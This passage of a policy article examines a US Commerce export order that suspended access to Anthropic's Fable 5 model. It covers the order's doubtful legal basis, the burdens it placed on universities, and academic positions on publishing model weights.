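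Universities might have had a harder time if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals, because international students would have lost access while their classmates kept it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A university knows which students hold visas, but a shared lab account or a homework tool built on the model usually doesn't record who is using it. The research exclusion wouldn't help either, because the researchers would be using a company's model, not one their research produced.

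The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an export of this kind requires a "release" of technology, and that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but people can also reverse engineer ordinary compiled software, and under the regulations, sharing such software with a foreigner in the United States is expressly not an export.

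Mayer Brown adds that BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the order ended.

These arguments are much stronger for a class that uses a chatbot than for a lab that holds a company's model weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release.

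Universities should also worry that Commerce issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. These letters usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Universities had no chance to comment on or prepare for it. The power to send these letters doesn't depend on a compute or revenue threshold, so Commerce could in principle send one to a university. The research exclusion would give a lab that planned to publish its weights a good defense.

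Before the export order, some researchers were already unhappy with Anthropic's own limits on how Fable 5 could help with AI research, Fortune (2026) reported on June 10. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work at Ai2, wrote that the limits made the company look "anti-science". Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. That could rule out the model for a hospital study whose data agreement forbids outside storage. Anthropic chose both policies itself, so the burdens they place on researchers don't come from the export order.

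### What academic groups have said about weights

No university association appears to have taken a public position on export controls for model weights. The closest statement is from COGR, the association of research universities, which defended the fundamental research exclusion in comments to BIS about other technologies. COGR also warned that a special licensing policy for sharing quantum technology with foreign researchers could unnecessarily complicate compliance. The same objection would apply to a special policy for weights, since a university would again have to track which lab members could see which files.

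Academics have said more about whether developers should be free to publish weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on this before its July 2024 report. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for computing researchers, replied in *CCC Responds to the NTIA's Request for Information* that the public still doesn't know how large models arrive at their results, and that researchers could start to find out if they had open access to the kinds of models that companies use.

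In Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), scholars urged the government to consider marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. They were writing about open weights, but the same test suits a hosted model like Fable 5. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities behind the June order were minor and that other public models could find them too. If Anthropic is right, keeping university researchers away from Fable 5 for nearly three weeks did little to reduce the danger.
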